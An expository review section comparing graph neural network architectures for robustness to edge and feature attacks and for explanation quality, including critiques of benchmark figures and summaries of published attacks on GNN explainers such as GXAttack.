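Part of this effect may come from how ROS is calculated. If an explanation changes by 20% and the class scores move by 0.1, ROS is 2. If a more robust model's scores move by only 0.05, the same change in the explanation gives a ROS of 4. The formula also divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original importance, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. Sparse explanations have many values close to zero, so they can get worse scores for changes too small to notice. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show whether the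 explanations really became less stable.

The smoothing step is a small filter after the network's first block of layers. It averages each position in the block's output with its neighbours, mixes the result with learned weights, and adds it to the original output. On FMNIST, this reversed about two thirds of the increase in ROS with almost no loss of sparsity. On ImageNette, it reversed most of a smaller increase, but clean accuracy fell by another 4 points. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference.

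Other filters gave mixed results. On FMNIST, a median filter reduced the ROS of plain gradients to 10.01, which is better than the score with ordinary training. But for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image, the same filter raised ROS from 9.19 to 11.94.

In a study with 65 graduate students, participants preferred the smoothed explanations. When asked whether an explanation gave enough information, they gave average ratings of 2.08 out of 5 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. They trusted the ordinary models least, even though those models were about 10 points more accurate on clean images in the study's two datasets, so clearer explanations evidently increased trust whether or not the model was more accurate.

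Separate tests measured faithfulness by how much the prediction weakened when the researchers removed the most important pixels. For plain gradients, adversarial training raised the faithfulness score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

These results support the claim that adversarial training changes gradient explanations, but they are weak evidence about the explainers and graphs in the GNN benchmark. Bhusal and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to explainers that work by altering the input, as GNNExplainer does. The loss of accuracy may also not be as large on graphs. It was 10 to 26 points on images and at most 2 points in the study by Loveland and colleagues, but the models, tasks and perturbation sizes also differed.

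The smoothing remedy would also work differently on a graph. In an image, the filter always averages over the same neighbouring positions. The closest equivalent for a GNN is to average over linked nodes, which a GCN already does in every layer. More averaging might make the gradients steadier, but it could also increase the influence of any fake neighbours an attacker had added.

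## How GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and GAT differ in robustness and in explanation quality

A GNN's architecture, as well as any defence, affects how strongly the model reacts to a fake edge or a little noise, because the architecture determines how each layer combines a node's own vector with those of its neighbours. If a model is too sensitive to the loss of one neighbour, both its predictions and its explanations may be easy to disturb.

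### One node, four update rules

Let $h_v$ be a node's vector before a layer and $h_v'$ its vector afterwards. A GCN takes a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, where $\hat d_v$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours plus one:

$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{\hat d_u \hat d_v}}\Big)$$

GraphSAGE, in its most common form, averages only the neighbours and has separate weights for the node itself:

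$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1 h_v + W_2 \,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

GIN adds the vectors and passes the total through a small neural network (MLP). The number $\zeta$ adjusts the weight of the node's own vector:

$$h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\zeta)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

A GAT computes an attention weight $\alpha_{vu}$ for each neighbour and for the node itself. The weights add up to 1:

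$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \alpha_{vu} W h_u\Big)$$

In this example, an account has a risk score of 0.9 and three neighbours with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the learned weights are 1, $\zeta$ is 0, and GIN's small network is omitted. GraphSAGE gives equal weights of 0.5 to the account's own score and its neighbours' average. Each neighbour also has three neighbours, which affects only the GCN. The GAT gives weights of 0.4 to the account and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to its neighbours, in the order listed. The table shows the result of one layer with all three neighbours and with one removed.

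| Architecture | All three neighbours | Without the 0.1 neighbour | Without the 0.8 neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.625 | 0.733 (+0.108) | 0.531 (−0.094) |
| GraphSAGE | 0.717 | 0.825 (+0.108) | 0.650 (−0.067) |
| GIN | 2.500 | 2.400 (−0.100) | 1.700 (−0.800) |
| GAT | 0.750 | 0.822 (+0.072) | 0.729 (−0.021) |

GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT average over neighbours, so the effect of losing one depends on how much it differed from the rest. The score rises without the low-risk neighbour and falls without the high-risk one. GIN adds the neighbours' scores, so its total falls by the missing neighbour's score, or by about a third when the 0.8 neighbour is missing.

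GraphSAGE can become less sensitive by learning a larger weight for the node's own vector. With weights of 0.8 for that vector and 0.2 for the neighbours, removing the neighbour with value 0.1 would change the result by only 0.043.

The difference between sums and averages matters most on dense graphs. A product in Amazon Computers has about 36 neighbours, so when the benchmark's noise removes 5% of all nodes, the product loses about two of them. If the neighbours are similar, their average hardly changes, but their sum falls by about 5%.

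GIN's sensitivity is deliberate. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) explain in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* that GIN was designed to give different neighbourhoods different vectors. A sum, unlike an average, can distinguish three neighbours that each score 0.5 from six that each score 0.5.

### The benchmark's results by architecture

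Lukyanov and colleagues averaged their GNNExplainer scores for each architecture. Higher is better for fidelity, and lower is better for sparsity and stability.

| Model | Fidelity, citation | Sparsity, citation | Stability, citation | Fidelity, Amazon | Sparsity, Amazon | Stability, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, 2 layers | 0.980 | 0.055 | 0.296 | 0.896 | 0.394 | 0.746 |
| GraphSAGE, 2 layers | 0.976 | 0.046 | 0.300 | 0.849 | 0.409 | 0.481 |
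| GIN, 2 layers | 0.974 | 0.076 | 0.494 | 0.881 | 0.525 | 1.469 |
| GAT, 2 layers | 0.982 | 0.045 | 0.370 | 0.899 | 0.388 | 0.947 |
| GCN, 3 layers | 0.982 | 0.045 | 0.272 | 0.885 | 0.262 | 1.004 |
| GraphSAGE, 3 layers | 0.950 | 0.041 | 0.257 | 0.832 | 0.317 | 0.921 |

GIN has the worst sparsity and stability on both groups of graphs. Two-layer GraphSAGE is the most stable model on the Amazon graphs. Its fidelity there is among the lowest, but the fidelity differences are within the spread, which is about 0.09 to 0.14 on those graphs.

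GIN's larger masks account for only part of its poor stability. On the citation graphs, its masks have 1.4 times as many non-zero entries as those of the two-layer GCN, so they should move about 1.2 times as far if each entry moves equally, but they move 1.7 times as far. On the Amazon graphs, the expected ratio is again about 1.2, and the actual ratio is 2.0.

Lukyanov and colleagues attribute GIN's results to its focus on isomorphic graphs (those with the same structure). They argue that most of a node's neighbourhood is important to such a model, and that removing even one node can move the graph to a different region of the model's internal space. They say GCN and GraphSAGE are more stable because they aggregate information more simply.

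This is partly right, since GIN's sum has to change when a neighbour with a non-zero vector disappears. But two neighbourhoods can have different vectors that are still close together. The size of the sum is a more direct reason for instability, particularly on the Amazon graphs, where each sum has dozens of terms.

The reasoning fits sparsity less well. The benchmark's GNNExplainer scored features but not edges, and its rule for zeros depends on whether an entry has any effect, not on the effect's size. All the two-layer models can use information from the same nodes. If the benchmark counted these feature masks directly, a model that used more of its neighbourhood would not necessarily get a higher count.

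GraphSAGE's separate weights for the node itself might explain why it was much more stable than the GCN on the Amazon graphs but no better on the citation graphs. Simple aggregation can't explain this difference either. In a GCN, the vector of a node with 35 similar neighbours gets only about 1/36 of the total weight, so the node's result depends almost entirely on neighbours that the noise may remove. With four neighbours, as in a typical citation graph, the node's own share is about a fifth, so GraphSAGE has less of an advantage.

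The benchmark can't confirm this, because the models differ in other ways. The GraphSAGE, GIN and GAT models use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, but the GCN does not. The GAT has 48 hidden values for each node, while the others have 16. GIN's small networks give it four layers of weights, while the two-layer GCN has two. Any of these could affect a mask, so differences between the six models in the table can't be attributed to their four update rules alone.

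### Averages that include the undefended models

Lukyanov and colleagues describe these scores as averages over all the defence methods, but the scores must also include the undefended models. For two-layer models on the citation graphs, sparsity averages 0.056 across the four architectures but only 0.011 across the seven defences. Adding the undefended models as an eighth condition raises the second average to 0.053, close to the first.

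The undefended models have a large influence on the result. Their sparsity of 0.347 makes up 82% of the total over the eight conditions:

$$\frac{0.347}{0.347 + 0.077} \approx 0.82$$

where 0.077 is the sum for all seven defences. For stability on the same graphs, the undefended models supply 51% of the total. On the Amazon graphs, their shares are 25% for sparsity and 31% for stability.

As a result, the architecture scores can't show which models benefit most from a defence. GIN's stability of 0.494 on the citation graphs could combine an undefended score of 2.50 with an average of 0.21 under the defences. Defended GINs would then be as stable as the average defended model, and only undefended GINs would be less stable than average. The same 0.494 could also combine 1.50 with 0.35, in which case GIN would be less stable than average even when defended. Publishing the score for each architecture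 under each defence would show which is true.

Some of the architecture scores are also inconsistent with the benchmark's other averages. If every average covers the same runs, averaging over architectures, datasets or defences should give the same mean. For two-layer models on the Amazon graphs, the mean sparsity is 0.40 when averaged over datasets or defences, but 0.43 when averaged over architectures. If the scores for the other three architectures are correct, GIN's sparsity should be about 0.41 instead of 0.525, which would make it no worse than GraphSAGE's.

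The results may also contain a copying error. On the citation graphs, the two-layer GAT and the three-layer GCN have the same fidelity, 0.982 ± 0.017, and the same sparsity, 0.045 ± 0.007. This could be a coincidence, but the two models differ in both depth and update rule.

### Adding a third layer

Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that more layers improve sparsity but harm stability. They reason that the neighbourhood grows faster than the explanation, so the explanation becomes a smaller share of it. A larger neighbourhood also gives noise more places to interfere.

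The architecture scores support the claim about stability only on the Amazon graphs. Adding a third layer made both models less stable on those graphs, raising the GCN's score from 0.746 to 1.004 and GraphSAGE's from 0.481 to 0.921. On the citation graphs, the third layer made both models slightly more stable.

But the citation result is one of those that conflict with the other averages. The two three-layer models average 0.26 for stability in the architecture scores, but 0.36 in both the dataset and defence scores. If 0.36 is correct, a third layer made the explanations less stable on the citation graphs too, since the two-layer versions of the same models averaged 0.30. Lukyanov and colleagues' general claim may then be right even though their architecture scores contradict it.

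SubgraphX gave the opposite result for sparsity. On Cora, the share of non-zero entries rose from 0.462 for the two-layer GCN to 0.862 for the three-layer one. Stability also worsened, and consistency fell from 0.966 to 0.707. Lukyanov and colleagues write that all their key conclusions also hold with SubgraphX, but their conclusion about depth and sparsity does not.

Their reasoning should apply especially well to SubgraphX, because they limited its explanations to five nodes. As the neighbourhood grows, an explanation of at most five nodes should make up a smaller share of it. Either the score measures something other than that share, or the two GCNs differed in more than depth.

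The three-layer GCN may have been run only without a defence. If so, the undefended two-layer GCN would have a sparsity of about 0.72, and adding a layer would increase sparsity by 0.14 instead of 0.40. The undefended models would then average 0.79, close to the published 0.801. Most of the apparent effect of depth would come from comparing an undefended three-layer GCN with a mostly defended two-layer one, although adding a layer would still make sparsity worse.

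### How the architectures hold up against edge attacks

Treating a node's own vector separately also helps GraphSAGE resist attacks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, start from the fact that changing an edge does not change a node's own features. A model that can give those features more weight can use information that the attacker has not altered.

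The proof compares two versions of a simplified two-layer model without non-linear steps. The first takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours. The second gives the node itself a fixed weight $\alpha$ and its neighbours' average a weight of $1-\alpha$. If linked nodes belong to the same class more often than chance, and $\alpha$ is larger than the node's share in the plain average, a harmful edge change increases the attacker's loss by less in the second version.

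A one-layer example shows why. Suppose a node and its three neighbours all have a score of 1 for the correct class, and an attacker adds a neighbour with a score of 0. The plain average of all the scores falls from 1 to 0.8. If the node's own score has a weight of one half and the neighbours' average has the other half, the result falls only to 0.875.

Zhu and colleagues then attacked models with two layers and 64 hidden units, making the changes to the graph before training. For each target node, Nettack could change as many edges as the node had. Metattack could change 20% of the edges in the graph. The table gives accuracy in percent, on the target nodes for Nettack and on the whole test set for Metattack. APPNP first classifies each node from its own features, then repeatedly mixes in the neighbours' predictions while keeping a fixed share of the original one. The last row shows results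 for a simple network that ignores the edges.

| Model | Cora, clean targets | Cora, Nettack | Citeseer, Nettack | PubMed, Nettack | Cora, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| GAT | 84.4 | 13.9 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 41.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 36.7 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 79.4 | 62.6 |
| No edges | 64.4 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 64.6 |

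GraphSAGE did much better than the GCN and the GAT under every attack in the table, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. The GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, but this helped little, and under Nettack the GAT was often less accurate than the GCN.

However, a separate term for the node itself is not always enough. GPRGNN has one, but its accuracy under Nettack on Cora was 21.7%, barely above the GCN's. The network without edges beat every model in the table under attack, so resisting these attacks may depend largely on relying less on the graph.

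GraphSAGE may also have had an advantage because Nettack's changes are designed for a GCN. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculated certificates, which don't depend on any particular attack. Each certificate proves that no set of edge changes up to a given size can alter a prediction. They combined the certificates into a score that rises with the number of correctly classified nodes and the size of the changes those nodes can withstand. On Cora, the GCN scored 1.40, the GAT 1.61, GraphSAGE 2.16 and APPNP 10.11. GraphSAGE still ranked above the GCN and the GAT, although by a smaller margin. However, the certificates apply to a version of each model that takes a vote over many randomly altered graphs.

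Both studies used Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. GraphSAGE was far more robust than the GCN on these graphs, but the two-layer versions had almost identical explanation stability in the benchmark, 0.300 and 0.296. The models and training data differed between the studies, but the comparison gives no sign that a more robust architecture has more stable explanations.

### Bounds for GCN and GIN under feature attacks

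Zhu and colleagues did not test GIN, but we can compare it with a GCN by calculating how far a change in the features can travel. Suppose an attacker can move every node's feature by up to $\epsilon$, and every node has $d$ neighbours. An average over a node and its neighbours changes by at most $\epsilon$, and a sum by at most $(1+d)\epsilon$. After $L$ layers with weights $W^{(l)}$, the limits on the change in the output are

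$$\text{GCN: } \epsilon \prod_{l=1}^{L} \lVert W^{(l)} \rVert, \qquad \text{GIN: } \epsilon\,(1+d)^L \prod_{l=1}^{L} \lVert W^{(l)} \rVert$$

With three neighbours and two layers, GIN's limit is 16 times as high if the weights are equally large. But GIN's weights will probably be smaller, because it can learn to compensate for its larger sums.

*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives a formal bound for GIN that also increases with the number of neighbours. It limits how likely the output is to move by more than $\sigma$ under a feature attack:

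$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sigma}\prod_{l=1}^{L} \lVert W^{(l)} \rVert_\infty \,\big(B L \Delta_G + \epsilon\big)$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible feature size and $\Delta_G$ is the largest number of neighbours any node has. With $B = 1$, two layers and an attack of size 0.1, the bracket is 10.1 when the best-connected node has 5 neighbours and 200.1 when it has 100.

The bound is too loose to show that GIN is easy to attack. With no attack ($\epsilon = 0$), the output can't change, but the bracket in this example only falls from 10.1 to 10. The bound therefore depends more on the graph and the model's weights than on the attack.

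In a GCN, the product of the sizes of its weight matrices limits how much an attack can grow from layer to layer. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) describes a defence based on this limit called GCORN, a GCN trained to keep its weight matrices close to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without stretching it, so a small change in the features stays small.

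### Robustness depends on what the attacker changes

The ordinary GCN and GAT held up relatively well against rewritten texts in tests by Lei and colleagues, but were highly vulnerable to changes in the graph's structure. Models that relied more on text tended to show the opposite pattern. Averaging could explain this, because it dilutes a node's false text with its neighbours' accurate texts but also mixes in information from false neighbours.

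The same trade-off could apply to GraphSAGE. If it relies more on a node's own features, fake links should affect it less and false features should affect it more. Lei and colleagues did not test GraphSAGE or GIN. They did test APPNP, which was again among the more robust models when the attacker changed edges before training.

The harm an attack does also depends on the type of data. Attacks on edges did less harm on PubMed than on the Amazon graphs, where structure is more important. In PubMed, the text alone is a good guide to a paper's topic, so models relied less on the graph. A ranking of architectures from one dataset or one type of attack may therefore not hold for another.

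### Do explainers find the same reasons in different architectures?

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov tested GNNExplainer on a task where they thought they knew the right answer. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to four layers to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs, which have links placed at random, from Barabási–Albert graphs, which grow one node at a time. New nodes in a Barabási–Albert graph tend to attach to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs. Each graph had 300 nodes and about three links per node.

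The models received four features for each node:

- its degree
- its neighbours' average degree
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other
- its core number, the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a group whose members each have at least $k$ links within the group

Every model classified the graphs perfectly. Since the two types of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the most important feature, but GNNExplainer often did not rank it highest. For Erdős–Rényi graphs, it rated the neighbours' average degree and the core number highest in every GCN except the two-layer one. In the GATs, degree was at best about as important as one of these two features.

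GIN's feature scores varied the most from graph to graph, which is consistent with its poor stability in the benchmark. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov suggest that GIN is more sensitive to structural differences because it can distinguish more of them. The scores also changed with the number of layers, the size of the hidden vectors and the random seed.

They conclude that the explanations are unreliable, but the answer they expected is questionable. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node adds three links, almost every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, core numbers vary. A model could classify the graphs from core number alone, and an explainer that rated this feature highly would then be right. Faber and colleagues warned about this problem, in which a model uses evidence other than the expected pattern.

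The variation between seeds is a more serious problem, but Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that it could come from the model's training, GNNExplainer's search or both. To separate the two sources, they would have to run the explainer several times on each trained model.

A harder task used randomly rewired versions of real networks that kept different amounts of the original structure. All the models were again perfectly accurate. On versions of the US airport network, the clustering coefficient had almost no importance for GIN but more for GCN and GAT, particularly on the graphs that kept the most structure. Equally accurate architectures may therefore rely on different evidence, in which case some differences between their explanations would correctly reflect differences between the models.

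This is hard to confirm with GNNExplainer alone, because in some of the tests by Kosan and colleagues, changing the random seed altered its explanations about as much as changing the architecture did. It is also hard to confirm with fidelity, because architectures respond differently when parts of the graph are removed.

### Are attention weights explanations?

A GAT appears to provide an explanation without a separate explainer, since its attention weights show how much each neighbour counts. Computing these weights involves no random search, so they are the same every time the same trained model runs on the same graph. They would therefore score perfectly on the benchmark's measure of consistency.

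But a high attention weight doesn't mean that the prediction depends on that neighbour. In the risk-score example, the neighbour with a score of 0.8 had a weight of 0.3, and the one with a score of 0.1 had a weight of 0.1. Deleting the first changed the result by only 0.021, while deleting the second changed it by 0.072. The first neighbour's score was close to the average of the others, so the result was nearly the same without it. The second neighbour's score was far below the average of the others, so it lowered the result more noticeably despite its smaller weight.

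Attention weights also leave out the message. A neighbour's contribution is its weight multiplied by its message, so a neighbour with a weight of 0.6 and a message of 0.01 adds 0.006 to the total, while one with a weight of 0.4 and a message of 0.9 adds 0.36.

Even the ranking of the weights can be misleading. In the formula that Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov quote from the original GAT, a neighbour's attention score before normalisation is

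$$e_{vu} = a^\top [W h_v \oplus W h_u] = a_1^\top W h_v + a_2^\top W h_u$$

where $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two halves of the learned vector $a$. The first term is the same for all of $v$'s neighbours, so only the second can affect their order. If two accounts have the same two neighbours, they must rank them in the same order, even if different neighbours are relevant to each account. The weights then reflect something general about a neighbour more than its relevance to a particular node. A later version of GAT, which Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov used, removes this restriction. The benchmark's GAT uses the original layer.

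Attention weights are harder to interpret in real models. The benchmark's GAT has three sets of attention weights in its first layer and one in its second. A node two links away affects the prediction through every path connecting it to the target. Each path has a different product of weights, with a non-linear step between the two layers. Averaging all the weights gives one number per edge, but that number doesn't correspond to any calculation the model performed. The weights also don't show which features mattered.

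Ying and colleagues found that attention weights identified the planted patterns less well than GNNExplainer did, perhaps because attention captures only part of the calculation.

Attention weights can still help someone investigate an attack. If a fake neighbour has both a high weight and a large message, it is influencing the node's vector in that layer. Deleting the edge and running the model again would show whether the neighbour also changed the prediction.

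## Attacks on the explanation itself, and guarantees against them

An attacker can change the explanation of a GNN's prediction without changing the prediction. Li and colleagues give the example of a social network where a GNN has correctly classified an account as malicious, and an explainer highlights the account's links with other malicious users. The attacker then connects the account to some ordinary users. The GNN still classifies the account as malicious, but the explainer may now highlight the new links, and a moderator who trusts the explanation might flag the ordinary users too.

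### Keeping the prediction and changing the explanation

Let $E_S$ be the edges that an explainer marks as most important in the graph $G$, and let $\hat{E}_S$ be the edges it marks in the altered graph $\hat{G}$. A prediction-preserving attack solves

$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; 1 - \frac{|E_S \cap \hat{E}_S|}{|E_S|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\hat{G}) = f(G)$$

where $f(G)$ is the predicted class and $\Phi(G)$ is again the set of graphs within the attacker's budget. If the explainer marked five edges before the attack and still marks two of them afterwards, the attack scores 0.6.

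Robust accuracy can't rule out such an attack, because it measures only whether predictions stay correct. A very robust model may make the attack easier. If no change within the budget alters the predicted class, the attacker can use every graph in $\Phi(G)$. A model that hardly responds to single edges also leaves the explainer with many masks that fit the prediction almost equally well, so a small change to the graph may switch the explainer from one mask to another.

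Good stability under random noise doesn't rule out an attack either, because the damaging changes may be rare. A graph with 299 nodes has 44,551 pairs of nodes. Suppose changing any one of 20 particular pairs would ruin an explanation. A test that changes 15 random pairs would include one of the 20 only about once in 150 tries, but an attacker who can work out which pairs matter needs to change only one.

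### Attacks that imitate the explainer's search

In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues designed two attacks on explainers that learn a mask, such as GNNExplainer. The attacker can add and delete edges, subject to four limits:

- The edges in the original explanation must stay, since deleting them would be a trivial way to change it.
- The number of changes must stay within the budget.
- The distribution of node degrees must stay almost the same, as in Nettack.
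- The GNN's prediction must stay correct.

The attacker knows the explainer's loss function and which edges it marked, but not their scores. Finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, so both attacks use approximations.

The loss-based attack fixes the mask values of the original explanation and learns values for all the other edges. It deletes the existing edges that lower the explainer's loss the most and adds the absent edges that would raise it the most. A weakness is that an edge can have a large effect on the loss without changing which edges the explainer marks.

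The deduction-based attack addresses this by imitating how the explainer learns. GNNExplainer raises an edge's mask value when doing so lowers its loss. The attacker therefore looks for changes after which raising the values of the original explanation no longer helps much. The attacker can't see the values the explainer passes through during its search, so the attack gives all the original edges the same value and compares the loss at several high values $\beta_i$ with the loss at zero:

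$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathcal{L}\big|_{M_{E_S}=\beta_i} - \mathcal{L}\big|_{M_{E_S}=0}\Big)$$

In the experiments, the values were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the loss averages 0.3 at these values and is 1.2 when the original edges are at zero. $D$ is then −0.9, so the explainer's search will strongly favour those edges. Now suppose the attacker adds an edge that supports the same prediction by itself. The loss with the original edges at zero might fall to 0.4, which raises $D$ to −0.1, and the search gains little from the original edges. The attack adds edges that raise $D$ and deletes edges that keep it low.

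Both attacks try every way of dividing the budget between additions and deletions. They discard any resulting graph that breaks one of the limits and, from the rest, keep the graph that changes the explanation most.

Li and colleagues tested the attacks on six datasets, explaining only predictions that an ordinary GCN got right. For two of them, the table shows the percentage of the original explanation that disappeared. The attacker could change two edges per molecule on MUTAG and ten edges on Products, another Amazon graph, where each explanation contained 25 edges. GSAT, the only explainer in the table not yet introduced, learns a probability for each edge.

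| Explainer | Products, random changes | Products, loss-based | Products, deduction-based | MUTAG, random changes | MUTAG, loss-based | MUTAG, deduction-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 21.1 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| PGExplainer | 7.7 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 44.7 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| GSAT | 11.9 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 26.1 | 68.5 | 69.9 |

Some of this change might have occurred without an attack, because PGExplainer and GSAT both involve randomness. The random edge changes are a partial control, since their results would include the same variation. The deduction-based attack changed 20 to 44 percentage points more of the explanation than the random changes did, so much of its effect seems to come from the attack itself. It was only slightly more effective than the simpler loss-based attack.

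The altered graphs also affected explainers that the attacks did not target. For plain gradients on MUTAG, the deduction-based changes replaced 53.5% of the explanation, compared with 17.7% for random changes.

An attacker who doesn't know the explainer's loss can use a generic one instead. Li and colleagues write that this version still did better than both of their baselines, but on MUTAG it changed 49.0% of PGExplainer's explanations, while a baseline that deletes the highest-scoring edges outside the explanation changed 55.6%. However, that baseline requires the explainer's scores.

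Keeping the prediction correct was rarely difficult for the attacker. On MUTAG, at most 4.2% of the altered graphs that the attacks tried changed the GCN's prediction, so the GCN was robust enough to these alterations even without a defence.

### GXAttack

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* introduces an attack called GXAttack, which assumes that the attacker knows everything about the graph, the GNN and the explainer. It targets PGExplainer because an attacker can follow gradients through the GNN and PGExplainer together. If $p_c$ and $\hat{p}_c$ are the probabilities of class $c$ before and after the attack, and $M$ and $\hat{M}$ are the two masks, GXAttack maximises

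$$\sum_c p_c \ln \hat{p}_c + \beta\,\big(1 - \cos(M, \hat{M})\big)$$

The first term is highest when the probabilities stay the same, and the second rises as the masks become less alike. The weight $\beta$ is 0.1 in the experiments. Adding or deleting an edge is a yes-or-no choice that gradients can't optimise directly, so the attack gives every possible change a probability, adjusts these probabilities for 100 steps, and then samples changes from them.

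The experiments used an ordinary two-layer GCN on seven artificial graphs with planted houses or circles. The explainer marked the top 25% of edges, and its accuracy was the Jaccard similarity between these edges and the planted pattern. The table gives the average accuracy over five trials on three of the graphs.

| Graph | Before | After GXAttack | Edges GXAttack changed | After 15 random changes | After rewiring 16 nearby edges |
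|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 nodes | 0.678 | 0.497 | 3.3 | 0.640 | 0.149 |
| 299 nodes | 0.641 | 0.375 | 5.6 | 0.638 | 0.045 |
| 1,018 nodes | 0.429 | 0.287 | 7.0 | 0.429 | 0.020 |

On the seven graphs, GXAttack reduced the accuracy of the explanations by between 0.088 and 0.267 while changing the predicted class of at most 0.2% of the nodes. Random changes across the whole graph had almost no effect on the larger graphs, because most were far from the node being explained. A stability test that used such changes would have missed the problem.

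Randomly rewiring edges near the node damaged explanations much more than GXAttack did, but it also changed the predicted class of 16% to 27% of the nodes, so GXAttack's designers don't count it as a successful attack. Yet about 80% of nodes in the 299-node graph kept their class, and their explanation accuracy can't have averaged more than about 0.056, since the average over all the nodes was only 0.045. Enough random changes near a node can evidently ruin its explanation without changing its prediction.

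Cosine similarity, which the benchmark uses to measure consistency, did not detect the damage. On the 299-node graph, the masks before and after GXAttack had a cosine similarity of 0.975. The similarity was lower, at 0.945, after the random changes, which left accuracy almost the same.

### Did GXAttack mislead the explainers?

The altered graphs also lowered the accuracy of explainers other than PGExplainer. In one run on the 299-node graph, GNNExplainer's accuracy fell by 44%, from 0.711 to 0.397. But the accuracy of a baseline that picks edges at random also fell by 44%, from 0.170 to 0.096. This baseline doesn't use the GNN, so the attack can't have misled it, yet it lost between 21% and 44% of its accuracy over six graphs.

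The way the study scored explanations could account for this. Adding an edge can bring another node's neighbourhood within reach of the GNN, so the top 25% contains more edges. Suppose the planted pattern has six edges and the neighbourhood has 20. A perfect explainer marks five edges, all from the pattern, and scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the attack doubles the neighbourhood to 40 edges, the explainer has to mark ten. At most six can be correct, so even a perfect explainer's score falls to 0.6. GXAttack can also delete edges from the planted pattern. Li and colleagues' limits would prevent this for any edges the explainer had marked.

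PGExplainer lost a larger share of its accuracy than the random baseline on five of the six graphs, so the attack probably misled it, though the effect was smaller than it appears from the raw figures. The probability of the predicted class also changed by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so the GCN may have reached its predictions differently after the attack. If it did, some of the new explanations correctly reflected that change.

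GXAttack had less effect on nodes that the GCN classified with at least 90% confidence, but the explanations for these nodes were less accurate to begin with, so there was less accuracy to lose. A defence that made a model more confident could therefore seem to protect its explanations even if it didn't.

Neither study attacked the explanations of a GNN protected by one of the benchmark's seven defences. Jaccard edge removal or GNNGuard might filter out some of the added edges before an explainer could mark them, but the attacker could respond by adding edges between similar nodes, as in the adaptive attacks on predictions. The benchmark's adversarial training changes only features, so it gives little reason to expect protection against altered edges. The 2026 study of saliency maps links smoother models to steadier gradient explanations, but only for small changes to images, so it doesn't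 settle whether defences protect a GNN's explanations.

### Explanations built into the model

A self-interpretable model might seem safer because it has no separate explainer to mislead. GSAT is based on this idea. It learns a probability $m$ for each edge and makes its prediction from a graph weighted by these probabilities. A penalty keeps each probability close to a base rate $r$:

$$m \log\frac{m}{r} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-r}$$

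This is zero when $m = r$, so an edge's probability should move away from the base rate only if that helps the prediction. Li and colleagues used GSAT to explain a GCN. Their deduction-based attack changed a larger share of GSAT's explanations than of GNNExplainer's or PGExplainer's on MUTAG, but a smaller share on Products. Learning edge probabilities during training therefore doesn't seem to protect explanations reliably.

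Even an explanation that exactly describes the model's calculation can change under attack. In the fraud example, the fraudster and the two original neighbours have risk scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the model flags the account. An attacker then links the fraudster to two accounts with scores of 1.0. The average rises from 0.8 to 0.88 and the model still flags the account, but the two new neighbours now contribute the most to the result. The explanation is still correct, because it changed only to match the new calculation.

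The overlap between the old and new explanations can't distinguish this case from a mistake by the explainer. With a model whose contributions are visible, such as the GPRGNN that Gosch and colleagues trained against edge changes, we could measure how much the basis for its predictions changes. Comparing it with an ordinary GPRGNN would show whether the training makes that basis more stable, as well as the predictions.

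### Using explanations to find an attack

Defenders can also use explanations, because a good explainer should mark the fake edges that changed a prediction.

Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, used explanations to repair attacked graphs. Their explainer builds a connected subgraph one edge at a time, scoring each candidate edge by how it acts together with groups of other edges. They attacked ten nodes from each of three citation networks with Nettack and with RL-S2V, which learns by trial and error which edges to change. They then explained the unreliable predictions, treated the edges marked by the explainer as suspects, and chose which to remove using a rule that assumes neighbouring nodes tend to be alike. They report that the GNNs became more accurate on the repaired graphs.

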